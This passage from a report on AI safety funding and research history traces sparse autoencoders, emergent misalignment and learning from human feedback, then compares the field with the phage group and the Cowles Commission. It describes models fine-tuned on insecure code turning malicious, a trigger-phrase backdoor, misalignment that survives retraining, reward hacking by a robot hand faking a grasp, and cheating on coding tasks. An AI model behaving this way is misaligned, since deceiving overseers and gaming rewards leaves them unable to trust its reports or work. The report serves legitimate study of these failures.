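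When several donors like the same project, each would prefer the others to pay. Lightcone Commons, a platform from the team that runs LessWrong, tries to solve this problem by having them split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $200,000 project, the first pays $150,000 and the second $50,000. Evaluators advise the donors and receive 2% of the money that donors entrust to them. Donors can choose whose advice to follow, so an unusual project needs the support of only one evaluator with a willing donor.

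### Money from the companies under study

Much of the new money comes from frontier companies or their shareholders. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The 5% would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation in KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

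Independent safety researchers may receive little from that fund. Anthropic says its safety and interpretability work will continue inside the company, and it has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of the money. Donations from its founders and staff are a more likely source of funding for independent researchers. Many employees have ties to effective altruism, and Anthropic used to match early employees' donations three to one.

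Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on their share prices. For example, Redwood helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and its main donor, Coefficient, expects AI safety to grow with wealth from OpenAI and Anthropic. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has forecast that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes.

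A researcher funded by a company's former employee can still criticize the company. But a project that would sharply reduce the company's value, such as a campaign to halt AI development, may get less support from its shareholders. MIRI's $10 million from Moskovitz shows that such campaigns can still attract a donor with large investments in technology.

The money could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely frontier companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI. If so, donors who look independent of one another could all have to cut their grants at once. Another respondent thought this might not matter much, because safety funding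 would be worth less if AI had stalled. That may be true of the research, but the organizations would have hired hundreds of people by then, and few of them could wait for company valuations to recover.

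## Three research lines traced to their origins

The history of an idea is better evidence of who influenced the field than an organization's budget or reputation. Three lines of research are documented well enough to compare. Small organizations produced the first clear result in two of them, and frontier companies produced it in the third.

| | Sparse autoencoders | Emergent misalignment | Learning from human feedback |
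|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | Anthropic suggests the general approach, September 2022 | None before the discovery | University researchers, by 2012 |
| First result | Conjecture, December 2022 | Truthful AI and collaborators, February 2025 | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 |
| Enlargement | EleutherAI, MATS and Apollo Research, then Anthropic, 2023; OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, and MATS fellows with Google DeepMind, June 2025 | OpenAI, 2019 to 2022 |
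| In 2026 | One tool among several | An active research subject | An ordinary part of building a chatbot |

All three lines succeeded, so they can't show how often a small group's first result leads nowhere.

### Sparse autoencoders

Because of superposition, a neural network can hold more features than it has neurons, so anyone who wants to interpret it has to infer the features from the neurons' activity. The LessWrong post *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* points out that ordinary linear algebra can't do this because many combinations of features produce the same activity. The problem becomes solvable if only a few features are active at once and none has a negative strength.

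Suppose two neurons represent three features:

| Feature | Effect on neuron 1 | Effect on neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A French sentence produces the activity (1, 0). But French at strength 2, with code and legal language each at strength 1, also produces (1, 0), because the extra effects cancel. The first explanation has a total strength of 1 and the second a total of 4, so a rule that prefers the smallest total picks the right one. If all three features were equally active, the activity would be (0, 0). A network can therefore pack features together like this only if they rarely occur at the same time.

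A sparse autoencoder applies this rule to real activity. It turns a model's activity into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activity from the list. It has to learn the features' directions as well as their strengths. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to minimize

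loss = (distance between original and rebuilt activity)² + α × (sum of feature strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. With α at 0.1, the French-only explanation has a loss of 0.1 and the three-feature one has a loss of 0.4. The loss is lowest with French alone at strength 0.95, where it is 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0975, so the penalty makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of the features it finds. If α is 2 or more, the loss is lowest when no feature is active.

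The mathematics is much older than AI safety. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges. University researchers later applied similar methods to the numerical representations of words, in one case with a sparse autoencoder. In 2021 Olshausen and other researchers applied sparse coding to a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models.

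Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022) gave safety researchers a reason to try sparse coding. It showed that small networks represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are rarely active. The paper proposed three remedies: build models that don't do this, use sparse coding to extract the features afterwards, or combine the two.

That December, Sharkey, Millidge and Braun tried the second remedy at Conjecture, the London startup, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They generated artificial activity from known features, twice as many as there were dimensions, so that they could check the answers. To their "slight surprise", a very simple autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly. It worked for a fairly wide range of penalties, even when the autoencoder had room for up to eight times the true number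 of features. The results on a small language model were unclear, but they published anyway so that others could start using the method as early as possible.

Conjecture kept its code private, so other people had to write their own. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, written by people preparing for MATS, reproduced the results on artificial data and made its own code public. It mentions that Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had reproduced them too.

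The same effort led to Cunningham's paper of September 2023, whose five authors listed their affiliations as EleutherAI, MATS, a Bristol student group and Apollo Research. They applied the method to two of EleutherAI's Pythia models. To measure whether a feature had a readable meaning, they had GPT-4 describe it from examples, then had a language model predict from the description when the feature would be active in other text. Their features scored much better than those from older methods in the early layers, but the scores hardly differed in the final layer. They also tested the features on Redwood's sentences about who gave what to whom, and could change the model's answer with fewer edits than a standard method needed. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) published the paper at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

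Anthropic published its own results, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), three weeks after Cunningham's first version. The paper explains why the team had abandoned the first remedy, which was to build models with one meaning per neuron. Suppose a single on-off neuron helps to predict which of four equally likely words comes next. If it switches on for only one word, the average error is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it switches on for two of the words, the average error is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, because its error is lower.

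Anthropic studied a smaller model than Cunningham's group did, but in far more detail. The model had one layer, and the part Anthropic examined had 512 neurons. A team of 24 trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of those neurons' activity and extracted up to 131,072 features. Features matched much better than neurons did across two models trained from different random starting points, with a median correlation of 0.72 against 0.46. This suggests that the features weren't just accidents of one training run.

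Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and his co-authors deserved credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. They also predicted that much of the remaining work would be engineering at a scale that suited frontier companies. An autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, applied to a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. No small organization could have done either, because none had access to the models' internals.

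Doubts about sparse autoencoders grew in 2025. Google DeepMind's team found them disappointing on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that common quality scores were about as good for networks with random weights as for trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a good score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a trained network has learned. Much of the early evidence relied on such scores. Researchers still use the method in 2026, though often to investigate something else, such as emergent misalignment.

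### Emergent misalignment

Owain Evans left Oxford for Berkeley in 2022 and founded Truthful AI, a nonprofit with a small research staff. In late 2024 his group was studying whether language models can describe their own habits. They had fine-tuned a model (trained it a little further) on examples of risky choices, and it then described itself as "risk-seeking", although the examples never mentioned risk. Evans suggested writing insecure code as the next habit to test, because Anthropic had published a suitable dataset.

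Jan Betley, a researcher at Truthful AI, and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and gave no warning of it. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model then rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40. Betley wondered whether it was actually misaligned, so he started asking it ordinary questions. It named leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests, and when a user complained about her husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze.

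Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues published the result in February 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. MATS lists Tan as one of its fellows. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions chosen because they brought out the behaviour, and about 6% of the time on a larger set that the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

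Evans initially suspected that the training had simply broken the model. In a long interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI safety research, he described the comparisons that persuaded him otherwise:

| Training data | Answers to ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without a warning | Misaligned 6% to 20% of the time |
| Secure code, for nearly identical requests | Misaligned 1% or 2% of the time at most |
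| Insecure code that the user wanted for a security class | Aligned |
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | Very rarely misaligned |
| Insecure code, but only after a trigger phrase | Misaligned only after the trigger |

The security class comparison is the most informative of these. The code was just as bad, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone, so the apparent malice seems to have mattered more than the code. The fourth comparison distinguishes the finding from earlier research that removed models' safety training by fine-tuning. Those models helped with harmful requests, whereas this one gave harmful advice unprompted but still refused to explain how to make napalm.

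Evans's explanation is that making the assistant more malicious in general is an easy way to make insecure code more likely. Once the model always writes insecure code, it has little more to learn from the data, which may be why the malice stays inconsistent. Training for several more rounds didn't increase the malice much. Evans (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk that April, that a newer model, GPT-4.1, was affected more strongly.

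Some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, took this as good news. If models learn good and evil as a single scale, a little training in good behaviour might improve everything else. Evans was wary, because models often generalize in unexpected ways. He also worried that a model might learn to be malicious only where nobody would notice.

Companies followed up within four months. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues wrote *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) at OpenAI, where they could study models that outsiders could not. They got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. But when they rewarded cheating on real programming tasks, the model became more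 deceptive without becoming broadly malicious.

They used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features that had become most active after the training, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment. The ten with the strongest effect included one they called a "toxic persona". Weakening that feature in the misaligned models made them behave better. Autoencoders worked better here than in most of DeepMind's tests, perhaps because the researchers did not know in advance what they were looking for. They also interpreted the features with the logit lens, the method from nostalgebraist's blog post.

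OpenAI found that 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to remove the misalignment. A mostly nonprofit and academic group later showed that such a remedy can be incomplete. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retrained the insecure-code models on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models passed the usual questions, but some misbehaved again when they had to answer in the format of a piece of code. The same happened when the group mixed harmless and insecure examples from the start:

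| GPT-4.1 trained on | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, answers formatted as code |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code | At most 2.1% | 43.3% |

The group also corrected one of the 2025 results. GPT-4.1 did become misaligned after training on insecure code requested for educational purposes, but only showed it when a question contained wording similar to the training data. The original comparison still shows that context matters, but not that an innocent reason for the code prevents misalignment.

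In a related remedy, *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that it is less likely to become malicious in general. Tan helped develop the technique in 2025, and Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used it in training its production models. In their smaller experiments, it reduced misalignment, but similar prompts could still trigger some of it.

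Academics have also studied emergent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training helps predict which questions it will later answer badly. At the University of Bonn, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Strengthening a single feature made some aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

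### Learning from human feedback

Frontier companies produced the first influential result in the third research line. In June 2017, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and two colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train an AI system to do things that people can recognize but can't easily define, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip.

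1. The robot tries various movements.
2. A person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices.
4. The robot learns to get high scores from the reward model, and people compare more clips.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, *A* or *B*. The chance that a person prefers the first clip is then

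*P* = e^*A* / (e^*A* + e^*B*)

If the scores are 2 and 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Statisticians had used this formula for comparisons since 1952. The robot learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

University researchers had done similar work on a smaller scale. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas had begun training agents on people's approval and disapproval in 2008. By 2012, groups in France and at Oregon State University had published methods that learned from comparisons. Christiano and his co-authors acknowledged that their basic approach was the same as the French group's. They added deep neural networks and made the approach work on much harder tasks.

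Small organizations influenced the research on human feedback indirectly. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Christiano had written blog posts about AI systems that act as their overseer would approve, and worked with MIRI on mathematical problems. His reasons for studying human feedback therefore came partly from the early safety community. But OpenAI and DeepMind paid for the experiments and supplied most of the researchers.

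OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and to text summarization in 2020. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same method. By then Anthropic and DeepMind were also training chatbots on human feedback.

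The compiler of the 2026 dataset of AI safety events counted 25 papers on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. Most developers now treat the method as a way to make a better product, and many use it alongside feedback from other AI systems or rewards that a program can check. Safety researchers still study how it fails. In one of the 2017 experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The vault that ARC imagined four years later could also be made to look secure on camera when it wasn't.

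The reward model can also go wrong in the way Truthful AI discovered. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on a narrow set of harmful preferences and then tested them on other subjects. The reward models preferred the harmful answer in 88% to 98% of cases, compared with 54% to 71% for language models trained on the same data. A standard test of reward models showed no large drop in ability, so a developer who relied on it could easily miss the problem.

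### Would the companies have got there anyway?

OpenAI and DeepMind developed learning from human feedback. They also had a commercial reason to continue, since a chatbot that does what people want is easier to sell. A small group could perhaps have trained the backflipping robot in 2017, but not GPT-3.

Anthropic would probably have arrived at sparse autoencoders without Conjecture. It had suggested sparse coding in print three months before Conjecture's report, and its researchers were already testing several versions. University researchers had the method too. But Conjecture tried the simplest version first and published its results ten months before Anthropic did. That likely saved Anthropic some time, and it gave people without access to a company's models something to work on. Without Conjecture, the method would probably have become popular somewhat later, and more of the early research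 would have come from Anthropic.

The case for crediting a small organization is strongest for emergent misalignment. OpenAI had the models, and Anthropic had written the dataset. Evans told AXRP that the effect was not hard to discover and that OpenAI could in principle have found it in GPT-4 years earlier. But when his group surveyed AI researchers before publication about what such experiments would show, hardly anyone predicted the result, so the companies had no reason to look for it.

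They might still have found it soon afterwards. Companies routinely train models on programming tasks, and in 2025 Anthropic saw a related effect when models learned to cheat on such tasks during training. But Anthropic's researchers already knew about Truthful AI's result, so this was not an independent discovery. Companies also don't always publish what they find. Evans gives the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and threatened users in 2023. Microsoft never explained in detail what had gone wrong, and outsiders had no way to investigate. Truthful AI put its code and data online, which is a large part of why so many others could follow up within months.

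The three cases suggest that small organizations make a modest contribution. In two of them, small groups produced the first convincing demonstration, using ideas, data or models from elsewhere. Companies then repeated the work on models that outsiders could not examine. University researchers already had much of the method in two cases, and in the third, emergent misalignment, they had at least shown how easily fine-tuning can undo safety training.

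### People who changed employers

Many of the researchers behind these results have worked for more than one kind of organization:

| Researcher | Part in the research | Career |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sharkey | First author of Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders | Conjecture, then Apollo Research, then Goodfire |
| Hoagy Cunningham | First author of the September 2023 paper | EleutherAI and MATS, then Anthropic |
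| Leo Gao | Led OpenAI's work on autoencoders for GPT-4 | EleutherAI, then OpenAI |
| Neel Nanda | Repeated Anthropic's 2023 results on another model | Anthropic, then independent, then Google DeepMind |
| Owain Evans | Led the research on emergent misalignment | Oxford, then Truthful AI |
| Paul Christiano | First author of the 2017 paper on human feedback | Berkeley, then OpenAI, then ARC |
| Jan Leike | Second author of that paper | FHI, then DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic |

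These moves make it hard to credit an idea to an organization. Christiano was already interested in human approval when he joined OpenAI, and he brought experience with large models from there to ARC. If Conjecture had never existed, Sharkey might have studied sparse autoencoders at another company, and either Anthropic or no one would then have had Conjecture's ten-month lead.

Researchers also change subjects. In December 2024, shortly before the paper on insecure code came out, Tan wrote an essay, listed in *Writing*, about why he was leaving mechanistic interpretability for a less ambitious kind of interpretability. Two of the three lines therefore share a researcher as well as a method.

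Some papers come from several kinds of organization. In June 2025 a group found that training a model on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even tips on extreme sports can cause emergent misalignment, at rates of up to 40%. Quanta Magazine credits researchers at Imperial College London, but three of the five authors were then fellows at MATS, a small nonprofit, and the other two, including Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind.

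## Early molecular genetics and econometrics, which universities took over

Like AI safety, molecular genetics, econometrics, psychoanalysis and molecular nanotechnology grew up around small groups with private money, and much of their early work took place outside ordinary university departments. All four are old enough for historians to know what became of them. Universities took over molecular genetics and econometrics but largely kept out psychoanalysis and molecular nanotechnology. Choosing two fields of each kind makes it possible to look for differences between the pairs.

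Four cases can't prove a rule, though. They come from different decades and very different subjects. They are also famous, whereas groups that failed early left few records, and Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* notes that most such groups are unsuccessful. Coincidence is another danger. If coin tosses decided whether each of the four fields had some feature, there would be a 1 in 8 chance that the feature divided the absorbed fields perfectly from the others. With five such features, the chance that at least one does so is

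1 − (7/8)^5 ≈ 0.49

A perfect match on one point out of five would therefore be weak evidence of a cause. The cases are more useful for refuting simple generalizations, such as the claim that research begun outside universities has to stay there, and for seeing how particular arrangements worked.

### The phage group

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A single phage can produce about 200 copies of itself in half an hour, which made phages attractive to Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist who wanted to know what genes are. Others had studied phages before him, but according to the National Academies Press, one of the most original researchers died young and another changed subjects, and neither left disciples.

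In 1940 Delbrück took a junior job teaching physics at Vanderbilt University. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993). At the end of that year he met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who studied phages at a medical school in New York. They spent the following summer experimenting together at Cold Spring Harbor, a research centre on Long Island that belonged to no university. In 1943 they got to know Alfred Hershey, of Washington University in St. Louis, and the three became the core of the phage group.

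All three therefore had university posts while the group was forming. The group was not an organization, so it was not a small independent organization in this report's sense. *Phage Takes* quotes Delbrück as saying that it "wasn't much of a group" except that its members told each other what they were doing and thinking. They did much of this during summers at Cold Spring Harbor, away from their own departments.

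Luria and Delbrück's best-known experiment tested how bacteria become resistant to a phage. Contact with the phage might make a few of them resistant, or a few might already have mutated by chance. The only way to find resistant bacteria was to add the phage, so there would be survivors in either case. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few bacteria, and comparing the numbers of survivors. If contact causes resistance, the numbers should differ only as much as random samples do. But a bacterium that mutates ten generations before the test leaves 2^10 = 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that mutates one generation before leaves two. Mutation would therefore give a few cultures far more survivors than the rest.

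Delbrück worked out the mathematics within two weeks, and Luria did the experiments. The numbers varied much more than sampling could explain. Their 1943 paper gave the first real evidence that bacteria, like higher organisms, inherit their characteristics through genes.

### Seven viruses and one bacterium

Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could seldom compare results. Delbrück negotiated what colleagues called a "phage treaty", in which researchers agreed to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Hershey, Delbrück and colleagues also wrote an outline of the field's working terms so that researchers would use them in the same way.

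The advantage of a common virus is easiest to see in an experiment by Hershey and Chase (1952), in *Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*. A phage consists almost entirely of protein and DNA, and biologists wanted to know what each of them does in an infection. The protein contains sulfur and the DNA contains phosphorus, so the two researchers could follow them separately:

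1. They labelled some T2 phages with radioactive sulfur and others with radioactive phosphorus.
2. They let the phages attach to bacteria.
3. They shook the bacteria in a blender, to tear off whatever was still on the outside.
4. They measured how much of each label came off, and how much turned up in the next generation of phages.

The blender removed 75% of the sulfur but only 15% of the phosphorus, and the bacteria still produced new phages. These contained less than 1% of the parents' radioactive sulfur but 30% or more of their radioactive phosphorus. Most of the DNA had evidently entered the bacteria, while most of the protein had stayed outside. Hershey and Chase concluded that the protein probably had no function in phage growth inside the cell and that the DNA had "some function". They warned against drawing further chemical conclusions from the experiments.

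They could build on other people's results. The year before, Roger Herriott had reported that T2 phages still affected bacteria after losing their nucleic acid. Because he had used the same virus, his empty shells were directly relevant to what Hershey and Chase saw on the surface of their bacteria. If he had used a different virus, nobody could have told whether a disagreement between the two laboratories came from a mistake or from a difference between the viruses.

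Delbrück's 1946 review, *Bacterial viruses or bacteriophages*, listed the concentration on a few viruses among four main reasons for recent progress. He was judging his own policy, though, and the group's most famous discovery up to then, about resistance, predated the treaty. The treaty also had a drawback. The Scientist's *Retroelements Guide Adaptation* compares Delbrück's insistence on the T phages to today's worries that biologists study too few species. The seven T phages normally kill the bacteria they infect, but other phages can lie dormant in a bacterium and pass to its descendants. André Lwoff studied these in Paris from about 1949, in a different bacterium, and his laboratory's research later helped explain how cells switch genes on and off.

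### The summer course

In 1945 Delbrück began teaching a summer course on phages at Cold Spring Harbor. Applicants had to pass a test on elementary calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers. This suited physicists such as Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and took the course in 1947. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* (National Academies Press) reports that until 1953 about as many recruits to the field came from the physical sciences as from biology. The figure apparently comes from *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), in which the sociologist Mullins made the phage group a standard example of how a new specialty grows.

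More than 400 people took the course over 26 years. According to the National Academy of Sciences, at least 30 of the about 130 students in the first ten years became recognized phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. No one knows how many would have done so without the course, and the same is true of fellowships in AI safety.

Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's annual report (1968) said that students in its courses "often learned what was important to do, and went back home to do so". The laboratory was praising its own courses, but this is an unusually clear description of how a short course can set a research agenda. Blue Skies and Bench Space says more bluntly that the course aimed to turn out "fully indoctrinated" members of the group. The course also taught practical skills, and Maloy (2024), in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, credits it and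 its successors with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world, partly through published manuals.

Delbrück's first phage meeting, at Nashville in 1947, drew eight people. Six years later, 272 scientists came to a symposium on viruses at Cold Spring Harbor, according to Cobb (2013), although it was also open to people who studied viruses other than phages. Between meetings, researchers kept in touch through an informal newsletter, the *Phage Information Service*. The Online Archive of California's *Guide to the Robert L. Sinsheimer Papers, 1952-1976* lists issues from 1952 to 1966.

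By then, universities were competing for the group's members. In 1946 Delbrück had offers from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), Illinois, Manchester and Cold Spring Harbor, and Vanderbilt promised him anything he wanted if he stayed. He chose a chair of biology at Caltech. Luria had moved to Indiana University in 1943, where his first doctoral student was James Watson, who later discovered the structure of DNA with Francis Crick. The group's students could therefore take ordinary degrees and look for ordinary academic jobs.

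### How much the phage group deserves credit for

Many of the best-known accounts of the phage group come from its own members and admirers, including a volume of essays for Delbrück's 60th birthday. Chisholm (2014), in *Deep Reads*, a guide to the histories, repeats a historian's warning against reducing the story to a few heroes. Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge*, writes that most people date molecular biology from a 1944 paper on DNA by Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty. The three, who did not belong to the phage group, had found that DNA could change the inherited characteristics of bacteria, eight years before Hershey and Chase's experiment. So the group can't take sole credit for showing that genes are made of DNA, and other scientists would probably have confirmed it soon without them.

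Delbrück himself came close to testing his way of organizing research. In the early 1950s he turned to the fungus *Phycomyces*, hoping to learn how organisms sense light and other stimuli. He again gathered a group, and from 1965 he ran eight workshops at Cold Spring Harbor, each about two months long, which attracted more than 100 people. Chisholm writes that Delbrück spent the last quarter century of his career on the fungus "to little avail". The leader and the place were the same as before and the training was similar, but the group did not produce another field like molecular biology. The choice of problem and organism evidently mattered at least as much as the summer gatherings.

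### The Cowles Commission

Econometrics uses mathematics and statistics to measure economic relationships. It owes much to Alfred Cowles, who ran an investment advisory firm in Colorado Springs and wondered how well professional forecasters predicted the stock market. *History of the Cowles Commission, 1932–1952* (Christ, 1952) describes how Cowles's study of their record from 1928 to 1932 got him interested in more fundamental research. A mathematician put him in touch with Irving Fisher of Yale, president of the new Econometric Society. Cowles agreed to pay for a research organization and a journal. The Cowles Commission opened in Colorado Springs in 1932, and the society's journal, *Econometrica*, began the next year.

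The Cowles Commission had few staff and found it hard to attract more. From 1937 it had no research director, and Theodore Yntema, a professor at the University of Chicago, turned down the job because he didn't want to move to Colorado. He accepted when the commission moved to Chicago in 1939. *The Cowles Commission Comes to Chicago* explains that it remained a separate nonprofit, but the university gave it four rooms rent-free. Control also began to shift to the university, which later chose the committee that replaced the advisory council chosen by the Econometric Society.

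Colorado was a better place for summer conferences than for permanent jobs. More than 100 visitors came in 1939, including the young Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, who met the statistician Abraham Wald there. Their conversations helped Haavelmo work out how economists could treat economic relationships as probabilistic and test them statistically. The commission based its programme on this approach after Jacob Marschak became director in 1943.

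### Why prices and quantities are not enough

The commission's central problem is known as *identification*. Suppose an economist wants to know how much less of a crop people buy when its price rises. Records of past prices and sales don't show this on their own, because every recorded price depends on both buyers and sellers.

In a simple example, *q* is the quantity sold and *p* the price in dollars:

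demand: *q* = 100 − 2*p* + *d*

supply: *q* = 10 + *p* + *s*

Here *d* represents changes in what buyers can afford, and *s* represents the harvest. Buyers really purchase two units less for every extra dollar. The economist sees only the price and quantity at which demand equals supply:

| Year | *d* | *s* | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest | 0 | +15 | $25 | 50 |
| Poor harvest | 0 | −15 | $35 | 30 |
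| Good harvest, poorer buyers | −15 | +15 | $20 | 45 |
| Poor harvest, richer buyers | +15 | −15 | $40 | 35 |

Only the harvest differs between the first two years. The price rises by $10 and sales fall by 20 units, which gives the correct answer of two fewer units per dollar. An economist with data from only the last two years would see the price rise by $20 and sales fall by 10, and would conclude that buyers purchase half a unit less per dollar. That estimate is a quarter of the true response, though it still gives a reasonable-looking demand curve. If only buyers' incomes had changed, the points would have traced the supply curve instead.

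More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The economist needs something that shifts supply without affecting demand, such as the weather where the crop grows, and has to know from a source other than the price records that it doesn't affect demand. Economists had described this problem in the 1920s. The commission worked out general conditions for solving it when many equations hold at once, and ways to estimate the equations. Lawrence Klein then used these methods to build a model of the whole American economy.

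ARC's puzzle about eliciting latent knowledge is similar, because more examples of the kind people can check wouldn't single out the honest reporter.

### Measurement without theory

In 1947 Tjalling Koopmans, who would soon succeed Marschak as director, attacked the National Bureau of Economic Research in New York, the other leading centre of economic statistics. The National Bureau was also a private nonprofit, so this was largely an argument between two independent organizations about what counts as good research. Its economists Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell had published *Measuring Business Cycles* the year before. The book identified the high and low points of each cycle, divided the cycle into nine stages and calculated averages for many kinds of data. Burns and Mitchell wanted to observe cycles closely before trying to explain them.

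Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, compared this to the work of Johannes Kepler, who described the motion of the planets before Isaac Newton explained it. He thought the comparison flattering but doubted that economists could follow the same path. Newton could also draw on Galileo's experiments, but economists can't experiment on a whole economy.

Koopmans argued that researchers can't decide what to measure without some theory. Burns and Mitchell had chosen seven series for close study, including pig iron production and railroad stock prices, and justified the choice in a few lines. Their methods also wasted information, since they reduced decades of monthly figures to the features of a small number of cycles. His most important objection was that a pattern in the data is "an instrument of unknown reliability" for predicting the effects of a new policy unless economists know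 what produces it. The pattern may result from the combined behaviour of consumers, workers and companies, and it may disappear if any of them changes.

Rutledge Vining defended the National Bureau against Koopmans in 1949. He thought that economists needed to explore to find good hypotheses, and that Koopmans was too confident about which theory to start from. Hongo's *T.C. Koopmans "Measurement without Theory" (1947)* lists the exchange that followed. According to Hammond's *Theory and Measurement at the National Bureau* (2009), the phrase "measurement without theory" seemed to sum up the difference between the National Bureau and the Cowles Commission when the Cowles approach was on the rise. The commission changed its motto from "Science is Measurement" to "Theory and Measurement" in 1952. But the National Bureau's methods survived too, and it still dates American recessions.

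The Cowles method soon had critics. Dimand and Rivot (2021) describe how the commission's large models clashed with the ideas of other economists at the University of Chicago. Milton Friedman, for example, wanted to test the models' forecasts against naive ones, such as a forecast that next year will be much like this year, and early models did badly on such tests. The quarrel was partly personal. In 1955 the commission moved to Yale and became the Cowles Foundation under James Tobin, who had been unwilling to move to Chicago to run it.

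In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the equations in such models would change when policy changed. For instance, if a government lets inflation rise because higher inflation used to go with lower unemployment, workers will come to expect inflation and demand higher wages, and the old relationship will break down. His objection was close to the one Koopmans had made to Burns and Mitchell, but it applied to models that Koopmans's own commission had inspired. In 1980 Christopher Sims called many of the assumptions that economists used for identification "incredible". To build a large model, they had to make many assumptions that a variable belonged in one equation and not another, often without good evidence.

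### Five points of comparison

| | Phage group | Cowles Commission | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course | Summer course from 1945 | Summer conferences, but no comparable course | MATS and similar programmes |
| Shared test object | Seven phages and one strain of bacteria | None, though its researchers shared a method | GPT-2 and Pythia in interpretability |
| Informal publication | Newsletter and yearly meetings | Limited, since it had a journal almost from the start | LessWrong and the Alignment Forum |
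| Concentrated money | Rockefeller Foundation, early on | Alfred Cowles | Coefficient Giving |
| Route into universities | Members already had posts | Rooms at Chicago, then a move to Yale | A few centres, and grants to professors |

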